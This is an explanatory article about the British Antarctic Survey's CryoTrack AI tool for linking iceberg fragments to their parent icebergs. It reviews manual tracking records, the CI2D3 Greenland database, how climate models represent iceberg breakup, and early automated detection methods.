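# The British Antarctic Survey's AI tool for tracking icebergs as they break apart

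## Icebergs, and how they were tracked by hand

On 5 February 2026 the British Antarctic Survey (BAS), Britain's national polar research institute, announced an AI tool that follows drifting icebergs through satellite images and links each broken-off piece to the iceberg it came from. "We've gone from tracking a few famous icebergs to building full family trees," said Ben Evans, a machine learning expert at BAS, in a statement quoted in AFP's *AI to track icebergs adrift at sea in boon for science* (2026). Evans, Lowe and colleagues (2026) had described the tool, a program called CryoTrack, two weeks earlier in *Icebergs, jigsaw puzzles, and genealogy*, published in the journal *The Cryosphere*.

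Tracking icebergs was a manual job before that, and largely still is. An analyst opens a satellite image, looks for the iceberg that was there last week, and writes down where it is now. The resulting records show what CryoTrack would add, and it was tested on one of them.

### Ice shelves, calving and fragmentation

An ice sheet spreads under its own weight, and in places its edge pushes out over the sea and floats. This thick floating ice, still attached to the land, is called an ice shelf, or an ice tongue if it is narrow and extends from a single glacier. Pieces eventually break off the front, a process called calving. They often form large, flat-topped tabular icebergs, which are called ice islands in the Arctic. Crawford, Desjardins and colleagues (2018) report in *Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection (CI2D3) Database Documentation* that Arctic ice islands are 30 to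 more than 180 metres thick and cover from a few thousand square metres to over 500 square kilometres. Antarctic tabular icebergs can be far larger. The largest on record, B-15, covered about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica, when it broke off the Ross Ice Shelf in March 2000.

An iceberg loses ice in two main ways. Seawater melts it from below, and it breaks into smaller icebergs (fragmentation). Tabular Antarctic icebergs lose far more ice to fragmentation than to melting from below, but the fragments have not yet turned into fresh water. Each fragment drifts on its own course, may break again, and may melt far from the other pieces and much later. Tracing where a glacier's ice ended up therefore requires following the pieces and knowing where each one came from.

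Ordinary satellite cameras work poorly for this because the polar regions are often cloudy and are dark for much of the winter. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) avoids both problems. The satellite sends out microwave pulses, which pass through cloud and need no daylight, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the orbit into a picture much sharper than a single echo could give. *The Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection (CI2D3) Database* (Crawford, Crocker and colleagues, 2018) explains that an ice island appears in these images as an angular shape, brighter than the surrounding water or sea ice because freshwater ice returns a strong echo. Ice islands can be harder to pick out when wind roughens the sea and changes its echo or when meltwater collects on the ice, and small fragments crowded together can be hard to tell apart.

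Detection means finding the icebergs in a radar image and outlining each one. Tracking means deciding which outlines show the same iceberg in two images of the same stretch of sea taken, for example, two weeks apart. If a large outline in the first image has no match in the second, but four new outlines appear nearby, those four may be its pieces. If so, the large iceberg is their parent and they are its children. A lineage, which the press usually calls a "family tree", is the chain of these links traced back through each break to the original iceberg.

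A person looking at the images tends to do all of this at once. CryoTrack starts from outlines that a person or another program has already drawn, and does not detect icebergs itself.

### The named icebergs of Antarctica

Names such as B-15 come from the U.S. National Ice Center, which the Navy, the Coast Guard and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration run together. According to the center's *Antarctic Iceberg Naming and Tracking Information*, its analysts have tracked Antarctic icebergs since 1978, at first only those at least 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) long. As satellite images improved, the center added icebergs with an area of at least 20 square nautical miles (about 69 square kilometres). An iceberg that meets either condition now qualifies for the center's *Antarctic Iceberg Data*.

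A name begins with a letter for the quarter of the Southern Ocean in which an analyst first saw the iceberg:

| Letter | Longitudes | Waters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° to 90° W | Bellingshausen and Weddell Seas |
| B | 90° W to 180° | Amundsen Sea and eastern Ross Sea |
| C | 180° to 90° E | Western Ross Sea and Wilkes Land |
| D | 90° E to 0° | Amery and eastern Weddell Sea |

A running number follows the letter, so C-19 is the nineteenth iceberg listed from quadrant C. The name stays the same wherever the iceberg drifts. When a large enough piece breaks off, the center gives it the iceberg's name plus another letter at the end, assigned in order.

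The iceberg A-68 shows how much detail such a record can hold. When it calved from the Larsen C ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, in July 2017, it was about 175 kilometres long and 200 metres thick, with an area of 5,800 square kilometres. The first sizeable piece to break off became A-68B, and the main body became A-68A. A-68C, with an area of about 175 square kilometres, broke off in April 2020. By December of that year the main body had drifted near South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, where it lost a corner, most likely by striking the seabed. Essary (2020) announced the new iceberg for the center in *Iceberg A-68D Calves off Iceberg A-68A*. (The center uses "calve" for later breaks too, though glaciologists often reserve the word for the first.) A-68D measured 10 nautical miles by 5, exactly meeting the length threshold, and one of the center's analysts had confirmed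 it on a satellite image.

A-68E and A-68F got their names within days. A-68G followed at the end of January 2021, and on 30 January the main body broke up again, producing fragments named A-68H to A-68M. The center stopped tracking on 16 April 2021, when the largest surviving fragment was down to 3 nautical miles in length.

So the record of an iceberg that once weighed about a trillion tonnes consists of thirteen lettered names, with positions and sizes, over less than four years. It leaves out what happened to the last named pieces after they shrank below the size threshold but before they melted. It also leaves out every piece that was already below the threshold when it broke off, such as one of 60 square kilometres and 15 kilometres in length, even if analysts watched it break off. The National Ice Center once also removed an iceberg from its database if it was north of 60° S and nobody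 had seen it for 30 days, according to an old version of its *Antarctic Icebergs*.

The suffix letters are also a weak guide to an iceberg's descent, since they give the order of naming and not the parent. In July 2025, B-22 produced two more named pieces, B-22H and B-22I. One analyst spotted them and another confirmed them on a radar image. *Icebergs B-22H and B-22I Have Calved From B-22F* (Doris, 2025) reported that both had broken from B-22F, which their names don't show. B-15 is a worse case, because it lasted long enough to exhaust the alphabet. Marine Link (2014) reported that a remnant named B-15T had split into four. One piece remained B-15T, and the others became B-15Z, B-15AA and B-15AB.

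A patient reader could piece together a partial family tree from announcements like these. The weekly table in the U.S. National Ice Center's *Antarctic Iceberg Products* would not be enough, because it lists each iceberg's name, length, width, position, region and date of last update, but not its parent or outline.

### Charts for ships, and positions from wind radars

In the North Atlantic, the International Ice Patrol tracks icebergs to keep ships away from them. The patrol, a US Coast Guard unit created in response to the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912, has watched the waters off Newfoundland since 1913, except during the world wars. Its staff enter sightings into a computer model that estimates how each iceberg drifts and shrinks from day to day, and they draw a daily chart from the results. In the 2025 season, when 250 icebergs drifted into the transatlantic shipping lanes, the patrol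 had no aircraft of its own and relied almost entirely on satellite images. The staff had little trouble with the large icebergs in the north, but they struggled to find icebergs less than 20 metres long and to be sure that an iceberg had melted, so they left icebergs on the plot for longer than usual. They concluded that satellites cannot yet replace aircraft.

The Canadian Ice Service shares the work and takes the lead from about October to December, when icebergs mainly threaten Canadian ships and coasts. The Government of Canada's *Ice and iceberg bulletin overview* describes much the same method. The service takes reports from ships, reconnaissance flights and occasionally satellites, then calculates where each iceberg will be at the hour of the bulletin.

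These services deal with far smaller ice than the Antarctic list does, but they mostly publish totals. Each number on the chart in the International Ice Patrol's *Iceberg Chart Information Sheet 2019* (2019) is the total of icebergs, small bits of ice and unidentified radar targets with estimated positions in the same one-degree square. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) distributes monthly counts, going back to 1900, of icebergs at least 15 metres long that crossed south of 48° N. Navigators need little more than these totals, but a glaciologist can't use them to follow one iceberg from chart to chart or find its parent.

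Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah has a record of Antarctic icebergs with positions at much shorter intervals. It uses scatterometers, satellite radars designed to measure wind over the sea, which produce coarse but frequent images. *A Comprehensive Database for Antarctic Iceberg Tracking Using Scatterometer Data* (Budge and Long, 2018) describes how the positions are found. Software merges the radar passes into a single image. A person then looks for the group of bright pixels that is an iceberg, compares it with earlier positions and with the National Ice Center's reports, and records the latitude and longitude. The positions are accurate to one pixel at best, and a pixel is between 2.2 and 8.9 kilometres across, depending on the instrument.

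The QuikSCAT satellite made daily images of the whole region possible in 1999. For days without a measurement, Budge and Long estimate an iceberg's position using a smooth curve between the known points, provided the gap is no longer than two weeks. Once a person has located an iceberg, their program automatically selects the surrounding pixels that resemble it, draws a contour around them, and calculates the iceberg's size and rotation.

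That database does more than the weekly table to connect an iceberg with its past. In *The Antarctic Iceberg Tracking Database*, Budge, Vorwaller and colleagues start from one sighting and follow the iceberg forward and backward through the images until they reach a major calving or breakup. The track ends there. Each iceberg has a separate file, with no field for its parent iceberg.

On 13 November 2026, Brigham Young University's *Current Antarctic large iceberg positions derived from ASCAT and OSCAT-2* had 39 entries, none of them a piece of B-15 or A-68. It included B-22F and B-22H, which had broken from B-22F sixteen months earlier. Their listed positions were about 900 kilometres apart. B-22I was not on the list. The university warns that large icebergs shed smaller fragments, that these can drift a long way, and that the list cannot include every dangerous iceberg.

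### The CI2D3 Database

To test a program that rebuilds lineages, one needs outlines and parents together, for small icebergs as well as large. The CI2D3 Database has them. The name stands for Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection, and the Water and Ice Research Lab at Carleton University in Ottawa built the database with the Canadian Ice Service. Evans and colleagues know of no other with comprehensive lineages for icebergs this small. (One of them, Anna Crawford, also helped to build it.)

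The occasion was a run of calvings at Petermann Glacier in northwest Greenland, which ends in a long ice tongue. Large pieces broke from the tongue in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and small ones in 2011 and 2013. The icebergs went south through Nares Strait, between Greenland and Canada, and on into Baffin Bay and the Labrador Sea. In April 2012 a ship's captain reported a piece 400 metres long at 42° N, off Newfoundland, that had probably started out in the 2010 calving. The Canadian Ice Service had meanwhile been collecting radar images of these waters for its sea ice charts, so the pictures were already in its archive. Crawford and colleagues list what the team got out of them:

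| Origin of the icebergs | Ice calved (km²) | Outlines | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petermann, July 2008 | 36.7 | 332 | July 2008 to July 2009 |
| Petermann, August 2010 | 301.8 | 9,658 | August 2010 to December 2013 |
| Petermann, 2011 | 4.4 | 502 | August 2011 to October 2012 |
| Petermann, July 2012 | 150.4 | 7,263 | July 2012 to December 2013 |
| Petermann, August 2013 | 0.93 | 30 | August 2013 |
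| Other northern Greenland glaciers | not comparable | 7,573 | August 2011 to December 2013 |

All the ice from the 2008 calving covers little more than half the minimum area for a single iceberg to be included on the Antarctic list. The database has 25,364 outlines, each showing one iceberg on one date, so the number of separate icebergs is much lower. The team took the most care with the Petermann icebergs, which make up about 70 percent of the outlines. Icebergs from the other glaciers were already afloat in their fjords when the team first drew them, and the team drew them only once a month in winter, when the fjords froze and nothing moved.

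The outlines come from about 4,400 images, nearly all of them radar images from the Canadian satellites RADARSAT-1 and RADARSAT-2 and the European satellite Envisat. More than nine in ten were of a type that covers a strip 500 kilometres wide at a resolution of 100 metres, which limits how small an iceberg can be and still be seen. The team's rule was to follow each iceberg until it had shrunk to 0.25 square kilometres, or about 25 cells at that resolution. They followed many icebergs further, some down to about 0.1 square kilometres, or ten cells, which is too few to show much of an iceberg's shape.

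The team assigned each calving to one person. They had considered dividing the sea into regions, but decided against it because an iceberg might cross a boundary and the colleague on the other side might miss it. The operator worked through the images chronologically, a month at a time, and tried to find every Petermann iceberg at least once every two weeks. The archive often allowed much shorter gaps, sometimes less than a day, but gaps were sometimes longer because an image was missing or poor, or because sea ice hid the iceberg.

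The way the operators drew the outlines affects any later use of them. They traced an iceberg from scratch only the first time they saw it. For each later image, they copied the previous outline, moved and rotated it to fit, and trimmed it only where they were confident that ice had gone. They did this because an iceberg's apparent size changes with the radar angle and the type of image, so tracing from scratch each time would have made every iceberg seem to grow and shrink from week to week.

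To measure how much the method helped, the team had five people trace four icebergs from scratch, five times each, with at least a day between rounds. The same people then repeated the test by copying and trimming outlines on four pairs of images. When they traced from scratch, different people's area measurements for the same iceberg agreed to within 8.4 percent, and one person's repeated measurements agreed to within 5.3 percent. With trimming, the figures were 6.2 and 2.5 percent. Crawford and colleagues counted 98 percent of the entries as trimmed outlines.

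This method is better for measuring how icebergs shrink, but it makes the CI2D3 Database an easier test than ordinary use for a program that recognises icebergs by their shape. Two successive outlines of an unbroken iceberg in the database are usually the same drawing in a new place, so they are more alike than two independent tracings or two outlines from an automatic detector would be.

### Deciding which piece came from which iceberg

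Every outline in the database has its own identifier and a field for the identifier of an earlier outline. If the iceberg has only drifted, that field points to the same iceberg in the previous image. If it has broken off a larger iceberg, the field points to the parent's last outline. (The database uses the terms "mother" and "daughter".) A user can follow these fields backward to trace any fragment with a complete record to the glacier it came from.

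The 2010 iceberg, for example, drifted out of Petermann Fjord and broke in two against Joe Island, in the channel outside, on 9 September. Its last outline before the break had an area of 248 square kilometres. Its two children, PII-A and PII-B, had areas of 85 and 158, a total of 243, so nearly all the ice is accounted for. A month later, in northern Baffin Bay, PII-B broke into three pieces of 85, 33 and 11 square kilometres, a total of only 129. Either PII-B had lost other ice since September or the outlines are less accurate than usual, and in both cases a simple sum of areas would not have identified the family.

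According to Evans and colleagues, the operators used their expert judgement rather than calculations to make each link, based on how close the icebergs were to each other, their shapes, and their appearance, including surface patterns and textures. (CryoTrack cannot use appearance because it works only from outlines.) The operators usually left the links for a given month until they had drawn the next month's outlines, when they could see what had become of each piece.

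This kind of judgement is probably close to certain for a big iceberg in images taken a few hours apart, but it gets harder as the gaps grow. Icebergs from the 2010 calving drifted 8.1 kilometres a day on average, or more than 110 kilometres over the two-week target. In that time a piece can break again or lose the edge that would have fitted its parent, and several pieces of similar size may be travelling together. Positions also differ slightly between satellite images. The operators found some images out of line with the coast, in places by more than 400 metres, which is most of the width of the smallest icebergs they had to follow.

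The operators could not identify a parent for some icebergs, which are called orphans in the database. Orphans had usually been drifting for some time before they showed any recognisable feature on a radar image. The team recorded an orphan only if it was larger than 0.25 square kilometres when first seen, and after July 2011 only if it was larger than 0.5, so an unknown number of small fragments without a known parent never entered the database. The operators rated each link they made as very certain, fairly certain or uncertain. These ratings are useful, but they are the operators' opinions of their own work. The two experiments with five people tested area measurements, and the five did not choose parents independently in either, so there is no figure for how often two experts would agree on a lineage.

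The links cannot be checked against anything better, because the radar images are the only evidence for most of these breaks. Evans and colleagues call manual judgement the most reliable method available, but they accept that its mistakes will affect any program's score on this data. They found at least one such mistake, where the database does not link two nearby outlines that are almost identical in shape and, in their view, surely the same iceberg. A program that linked them would be marked wrong for a correct answer. The researchers believe that such cases are rare.

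## How climate models came to include icebergs, and what they lacked

Evans and colleagues note that about half of the fresh water leaving the Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets leaves as icebergs. *Modeling the breakup of tabular icebergs* (England, Wagner and Eisenman, 2020) puts the Antarctic share at about 1,300 billion tonnes a year out of 2,750 billion. Ice that melts from the underside of an ice shelf enters the sea at the shelf, but an iceberg carries its fresh water away and releases it as it melts. The iceberg B-17 broke from the Ross Ice Shelf in 2000. One of its pieces, B-17A, drifted along the coast in sea ice for more than a decade and fell apart in 2015 near South Georgia, on the far side of the continent.

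### What the meltwater does

Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so it tends to lie on top and resist mixing with the water below. Oceanographers call this layering stratification. Around Antarctica the deep water is warmer than the water just below the surface, so stronger layering keeps heat in the deep water and helps sea ice form. Near the coast, cold, salty water sinks and spreads along the sea floor into the other oceans as Antarctic Bottom Water. A large amount of fresh water on the continental shelf could reduce how much of this bottom water forms, according to England and colleagues, while the same amount in the open ocean might instead affect the Antarctic Circumpolar Current, which flows eastward around the continent.

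Measurements from beside a giant iceberg are rare. In February 2021 researchers on a British ship launched an underwater glider, a small unmanned vehicle, 23 kilometres from A-68A. It got stuck under the iceberg for about two weeks, but stayed within 75 kilometres of it for 49 days and recorded 265 profiles of temperature and salinity. In *Giant iceberg meltwater increases upper-ocean stratification and vertical mixing*, Lucas, Brearley and colleagues (2025) used these profiles and found two opposite effects. Fresh water running off the iceberg formed a cold cap 9 to 16 metres deep and strengthened the layering near the surface. Meltwater from the base rose and pulled deeper water up with it. They estimate that about 73 cubic metres of water had risen under each square metre of sea, and that only half a cubic metre of this was melted ice. This mixing wore away the cold layer that normally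 separates the surface from the warm, nutrient-rich water below.

Where an iceberg melts also matters because it releases nutrients. Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of the food chain, are short of iron in much of the Southern Ocean, and icebergs carry iron in the ground-up rock frozen into them. The algae take up carbon, and some of it sinks when they die. By one estimate, giant icebergs account for 10 to 20 percent of the carbon that sinks in the Southern Ocean, though individual icebergs differ enormously.

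Taylor, Pryer and colleagues (2026), in *Giant iceberg behaviour impacts regional biogeochemical cycling in the Southern Ocean*, compared water samples from around two of the largest icebergs. A-76A had calved in 2021 and drifted north quickly. In early 2023 the water around it averaged 3.32 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre, about nine times the usual level for the area. Around A-23A, sampled late that year, the figure was 0.39, with no sign of a bloom. A-23A had calved in 1986 and sat on the seabed for more than thirty years, losing a quarter of its area and perhaps much of the sediment in its outer layers. This history is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the difference, because the surrounding water also differed and the ship stayed near A-23A too briefly to rule out a later bloom. Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *Not all icebergs are equal* (2026) quotes Michael Meredith,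 one of the researchers, as saying that each iceberg's role in the carbon cycle is now "much harder to predict".

A-23A complicated the comparison in January 2026, when satellite images showed a large bloom spreading from the many pieces it had broken into. Grant Bigg, an oceanographer at the University of Sheffield, told NASA that the bloom was too big and too clearly centred on the icebergs to be unconnected. It is hard to tell from one iceberg whether the breakup, the warmer water or the different supply of nutrients farther north caused the bloom.

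### From coastal runoff to drifting particles

The simplest way to handle icebergs in an ocean model is to leave them out and add all the fresh water an ice sheet loses in a year to the sea at the coast, as if it came from rivers. A somewhat better method uses a fixed map to spread the icebergs' share of that water over the areas where they usually melt, or spreads it evenly over the sea south of 60° S. Neither method can respond when the winds change or an ice shelf loses an unusual amount of ice.

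In the 1990s Bigg and colleagues wrote a model that calculates the paths of icebergs from winds and currents, and other groups adapted it. In *NEMO–ICB (v1.0)*, Marsh, Ivchenko and colleagues (2015) built a version into NEMO, a widely used European ocean model. NEMO is also the ocean component of the UK Earth System Model, which British scientists use to simulate the whole climate, including the carbon cycle.

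The iceberg module collects ice at points along the coast where icebergs calve, and releases an iceberg when enough has built up. The icebergs come in ten size classes, according to NEMO's *Handling of icebergs (ICB)*. They are 40 to 250 metres thick, and the largest are about a kilometre long. The module moves each one as a single point, or particle, and one particle can represent a cluster of small icebergs of the same size. This limits the computation needed.

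Marsh and colleagues took their equations from an American model, and Huth, Adcroft and Sergienko (2022), in *Parameterizing tabular-iceberg decay in an ocean model*, write out a closely related set in full. An iceberg's motion follows from Newton's second law:

mass × acceleration = Coriolis force + force from the slope of the sea + air drag + water drag + sea-ice drag + wave force

The Coriolis force comes from the Earth's rotation and turns moving ice to the left in the Southern Hemisphere. The slope matters because the sea surface is not quite level, and an iceberg tends to slide downhill. The three drag forces have similar formulas. For air it is

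air drag = ρ × (0.65 × W × F + 0.0055 × L × W) × s²

where ρ is the density of air, L and W are the iceberg's length and width, F is its height above the water, and s is the speed of the wind relative to the ice. The first term in the brackets is the wind's push against the side, and the second is its friction along the top.

Drag grows with an iceberg's surface, while the Coriolis and slope forces grow with its mass. A small iceberg therefore responds mainly to the wind, and a large one mainly to the current. England and colleagues give a rule of thumb that small icebergs move through the water at about 2 percent of the wind speed. In a steady wind of 10 metres a second, that is about 17 kilometres a day, so a small piece can soon drift away from the giant iceberg it broke off.

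Three formulas shrink the iceberg, each giving a loss in metres a day:

melting from below = 0.58 × v^0.8 × (T + 4) / L^0.2

melting at the sides = 0.00762 × T + 0.00129 × T²

wave erosion = (1/12) × S × (1 + cos(π × A³)) × (T + 2)

T is the sea surface temperature in degrees Celsius, and v is the speed of the water past the ice in metres per second. A is the fraction of the sea covered by sea ice; at full cover the cosine is −1 and wave erosion stops. S is the roughness of the sea: S = (2/3) × √s + s/10, where s is here the wind speed relative to the water. The ice loss calculated by the first formula reduces the iceberg's thickness, and the losses calculated by the other two reduce its length and width.

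For an iceberg a kilometre long in open water at 2 °C, with a wind of 10 metres a second and water moving past it at 0.13 metres a second, the calculated daily losses are about 17 centimetres from below, 2 centimetres from melting at the sides and 2.1 metres from waves. Waves also account for most of the ice that Antarctic icebergs lose in NEMO, at 81 percent.

Marsh and colleagues used NEMO to simulate the years 1976 to 2005 twice, to see what the icebergs changed. Both runs received the same amount of fresh water, but in one it all entered at the coast, while in the other icebergs carried 1,140 billion of Antarctica's 2,210 billion tonnes a year out to sea. With icebergs, the surface water around much of Antarctica became saltier by about 0.1 parts per thousand, because less fresh water entered there, and the deeper water became fresher. The total mass of Antarctic sea ice fell by 2.9 percent.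 Sea ice covered up to 20 percent less of the surface in parts of the eastern Weddell Sea, but increased in the Bellingshausen Sea. Currents changed far beyond the polar regions, but thirty years is too short for the deep ocean to settle, so the deeper changes are provisional.

Adding icebergs increased sea ice in one earlier model and reduced it in another. Marsh and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the runs without icebergs, used for comparison, treated Antarctica's fresh water differently, with one spreading it over the whole globe and the other adding it at the coast.

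The module did well in some tests. It simulated about 200 billion tonnes of icebergs north of 66° S, close to satellite estimates. It did badly off Newfoundland, where about 40 simulated icebergs a year drifted south of 48° N, compared with an observed long-term average of about 400. NEMO also releases icebergs' meltwater into the top level of the ocean, which leaves out the upwelling that the glider measured beneath A-68A. Lucas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that climate models still did not explicitly represent how icebergs affect the surrounding water, which they attributed mainly to a shortage of field measurements.

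### The missing giants

The bigger omission was large icebergs. The largest in these modules cover about 3 square kilometres, but icebergs larger than that make up more than 95 percent of the ice that calves from Antarctica. Modellers kept the total amount of ice right by releasing it all as many small icebergs, which melt sooner and drift differently from large ones.

Adding giant icebergs to such a model is harder than adding another size class, because the model treats each iceberg as a point. A point has no extent, so it cannot be pushed by different currents at each end, and it does not press on the water or push it aside. For these reasons, Stern (2017) considers point particles suitable mainly for icebergs smaller than one cell of the ocean model's grid. When modellers added giant icebergs anyway, the icebergs lasted far too long. England and colleagues simulated 10,000 icebergs of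 300 square kilometres that decayed only through melting and wave erosion. In open water, the simulated icebergs lasted 25 to 30 years, whereas B-17A, a real iceberg of about the same size, lasted 15 months.

This is unsurprising given the melt formulas. At two metres a day, melting would soon destroy an iceberg a few hundred metres wide, but it would take two decades to destroy one 15 kilometres wide. Something else must destroy giant icebergs, and satellite measurements suggested that they break apart.

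Tournadre, Bouhier and colleagues (2015), in *Large icebergs characteristics from altimeter waveforms analysis*, used satellite altimeters, radars that measure height, to find how far large Antarctic icebergs stood above the water. They combined these heights with the tracks and sizes in existing databases to estimate the volume of ice each year from 2002 to 2012. Breaking into smaller icebergs accounted for 80 percent of the loss and melting from below for 18 percent. NEMO's split between waves and melting from below is almost the same, but this is a coincidence, since NEMO's icebergs do not break up. An unusually large amount of ice had calved between 1997 and 2002, and the total volume afloat fell by more than half during the study, so the proportions may differ in more typical periods.

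Icebergs differ in how they break up. Bouhier, Tournadre and colleagues (2018), in *Melting and fragmentation laws from the evolution of two large Southern Ocean icebergs*, followed B-17A and the much larger C-19A through the open sea. C-19A lost three quarters of its volume by breaking. It shed about 2.6 square kilometres a day in cold water and 9.5 a day once the water was above 0 °C, and twice lost more than 300 square kilometres in ten days. B-17A hardly broke at all during its first eight months in open water, when it shrank mostly by melting. It then ran aground near South Georgia, began to break up quickly, and collapsed within days of floating free. The team found that breakup was correlated with warmer water and faster drift, and proposed a formula based on the two.

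### Rules for breaking an iceberg

England and colleagues based their rule on the footloose mechanism. Waves and warm surface water cut a notch into the iceberg at the waterline until the ice above it collapses. This leaves a shelf of ice, or foot, sticking out under water. The foot is buoyant, so it pushes upward and bends the edge of the iceberg. When the foot is long enough, the edge snaps off, and then a new notch begins to form.

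The theory of bending beams predicts how wide the broken strip will be:

l = π / (2√2) × (B / (g × ρ))^(1/4)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of seawater and B is the stiffness of the ice, which rises steeply with thickness. For typical tabular icebergs the formula gives a few hundred metres. England and colleagues made each piece three times as long as it was wide, with an area of about 0.25 square kilometres.

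They drew the number of pieces that break off each day from a Poisson distribution, the usual description of random events with a known average rate, and set the average at four. On about one day in 55, nothing breaks off. The parent iceberg stops breaking when it is shorter than about 900 metres or when sea ice covers more than half the water around it, and the pieces never break again. With this rule, the simulated icebergs of 300 square kilometres lasted one to three years.

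The size and breakup of the icebergs also affected where the meltwater went. When England and colleagues released only small icebergs, 60 percent of the fresh water entered the sea within 100 kilometres of the coast. When they released large icebergs that could not break, it spread almost evenly over the Southern Ocean, and 30 percent of it went north of 40° S, although real icebergs rarely get beyond 45° S. When they included breakup, the meltwater was concentrated in two regions, one running from the Weddell Sea into the South Atlantic and the other off East Antarctica. The icebergs in this model cannot affect the ocean, so the experiment did not show how the currents or the sea ice would respond.

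The constant rate is the weak point. It removes four pieces a day, totalling one square kilometre, whatever the weather or the size of the iceberg, whereas B-17A broke up slowly at first and suddenly at the end. Huth, Adcroft and Sergienko replaced the constant rate with a calculation. Their model tracks the area of the foot, which grows as waves erode the ice above the waterline and shrinks as the submerged ice melts. A piece breaks off when the foot is large enough to snap off a strip of the predicted size, so icebergs break faster in warm, rough seas. The model removes the lost area from all sides of the parent iceberg, which keeps its shape.

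They ran this inside a full model of the ocean and sea ice, with icebergs of up to 1,000 square kilometres. To limit the computation, the model holds new pieces next to their parent until they total a billion tonnes, then releases them as one particle. This cut the number of particles by a factor of seven. The large icebergs stopped drifting far to the north, and their paths and areas matched observations much more closely. The team reports results on the icebergs and their meltwater, so the effect of breakup on currents and sea ice remains largely unanswered here too.

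The stiffness and strength of iceberg ice are poorly known, so the researchers tried several values. For ice 250 metres thick, these produced pieces between 216 and 384 metres wide. For anyone who tracks icebergs, the most useful finding is that this difference in size changed the map of Antarctic meltwater more than realistic changes in how fast the icebergs broke. Wind helped small pieces leave the coastal current, while larger ones tended to follow the icebergs they broke from.

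Both rules only wear away edges, but giant icebergs also split across the middle. Huth, Adcroft and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ocean currents break up a tabular iceberg* that A-68A broke up in December 2020 over water much deeper than its keel, and they attribute the breakup to currents. Models that represent an iceberg as a point particle cannot reproduce such a break.

### What a record of lineages could supply

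A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose two icebergs, each 300 square kilometres in area and 250 metres thick, leave the sea ice at the same place and follow the same course. They drift at 0.13 metres a second (about 11 kilometres a day), the speed Lucas and colleagues estimated for A-68A. Each sheds one square kilometre a day, as in England and colleagues' rule, but one starts at once and the other after 100 days. The calculation ignores melting of the parent icebergs.

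| Distance from the sea ice | Ice shed if breakup starts at once (km²) | Ice shed if breakup starts after 100 days (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,100 km | 100 | 0 |
| 1,100 to 2,200 km | 100 | 100 |
| 2,200 to 3,300 km | 100 | 100 |
| 3,300 to 4,400 km | 0 | 100 |

The iceberg that breaks up early sheds about 21 billion tonnes of ice in the first 1,100 kilometres, where the late one sheds none. On average, its pieces begin drifting separately 1,650 kilometres from the sea ice, compared with 2,750 for the late one. How much farther they carry the fresh water depends on their size. At the rate of side loss calculated earlier, a piece 290 metres wide would disappear in about 140 days, while one a kilometre wide could last well over a year.

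Modellers have few observations to check their breakup formulas against. England and colleagues admit that observations only loosely constrain their rate of four pieces a day. With rates measured on many icebergs, in waters of different temperatures, modellers could test whether the formulas hold beyond the few icebergs that scientists have studied closely. Repeated outlines of each iceberg would suit this better than the National Ice Center's areas, which are too crude because they are calculated from a length and a width, as if every iceberg were a rectangle.

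The sizes of the pieces are also uncertain, and Huth, Adcroft and Sergienko suggest using high-resolution observations to narrow the range. Tournadre (2016) likewise says that modelling the fresh water better requires accounting for the transfer of ice from large icebergs to small ones. A record linking each parent iceberg to its pieces would show that transfer directly, by listing what each iceberg broke into and when.

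Working out where the pieces go also requires telling icebergs apart, and even giant ones can be mistaken for one another. Bouhier and colleagues compared existing tracks of B-17A with satellite images and found that in the crowded waters of the Weddell Sea, both the National Ice Center and Brigham Young University had repeatedly followed the wrong iceberg. Small fragments have no names, and a model that moves them north with the wind has to rely on general patterns of where small icebergs occur.

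CryoTrack's links between parent icebergs and their fragments could help to fill these gaps. However, an outline gives an iceberg's area but not its thickness, so calculating its mass also requires altimeter data or an assumed thickness. Small fragments are another limit. The strips that break off in Huth, Adcroft and Sergienko's model cover only about 0.14 to 0.44 square kilometres, and the CI2D3 team's rule was to follow icebergs down to 0.25 square kilometres. An Antarctic record with the same cutoff would miss many of these strips, although the parent's shrinking outline would still show roughly how much ice had been lost.

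## Finding and following icebergs automatically before CryoTrack

*Mapping the extent of giant Antarctic icebergs with deep learning* (Braakmann-Folgmann, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) reports that a person needs several minutes to outline one giant iceberg on a radar image. Most icebergs are smaller, but *Unsupervised machine learning detection of iceberg populations within sea ice* (Evans, Faul and colleagues, 2023) reports about 3,700 at a time off Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. Even at one minute each, outlining them by hand would take more than 60 hours for a single date. Researchers have been trying to automate the job since the 1990s and have focused mostly on detection, which has to come before tracking.

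### Why icebergs are hard to pick out

Icebergs usually look bright on radar images, but when their surface thaws, the echo weakens and they can look as dark as the sea around them, or darker. Brightness also depends on the angle at which the radar beam hits the ice, which changes across an image several hundred kilometres wide. A giant iceberg can fade from one side to the other, and crevasses can divide its surface into light and dark patches, so a program may detect it as several objects.

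The background varies just as much. Calm water and thin sea ice look dark, rougher sea ice looks brighter, and old sea ice can be as bright as an iceberg. Wind also brightens the water, and how much depends on the wind's direction relative to the satellite. A ship can look like a small iceberg, since both are bright spots on dark water. A brightness level that separates icebergs from everything else in one image may therefore not work in the next.

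### Thresholds and edges

Early programs relied on brightness to find icebergs. The most common method, called constant false alarm rate, compares the brightness of a small window of pixels with that of a larger window around it. The operator decides how many false alarms are acceptable, and from that the program calculates how much brighter than its surroundings a spot must be to count as an iceberg.

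This method works for scattered icebergs in open water. Evans and colleagues cite a 2021 version that reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.92 in open Arctic water, meaning that 72 percent of the icebergs it reported were real and that it found 92 percent of the real ones. In Arctic sea ice, a 2019 version found only 8 to 22 percent of the icebergs, and more than 90 percent of its reports were false. The method also has trouble where icebergs are crowded together, because neighbouring icebergs brighten the background. An iceberg larger than the outer window leaves no background to compare it with.

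Silva and Bigg's (2005) program searched Envisat satellite images for edges, where brightness changes abruptly. It divided each image into regions along those edges and used each region's area and shape to identify icebergs. It found 70 percent of the icebergs and 70 percent of their total area, but it worked only on winter images and still needed human intervention.

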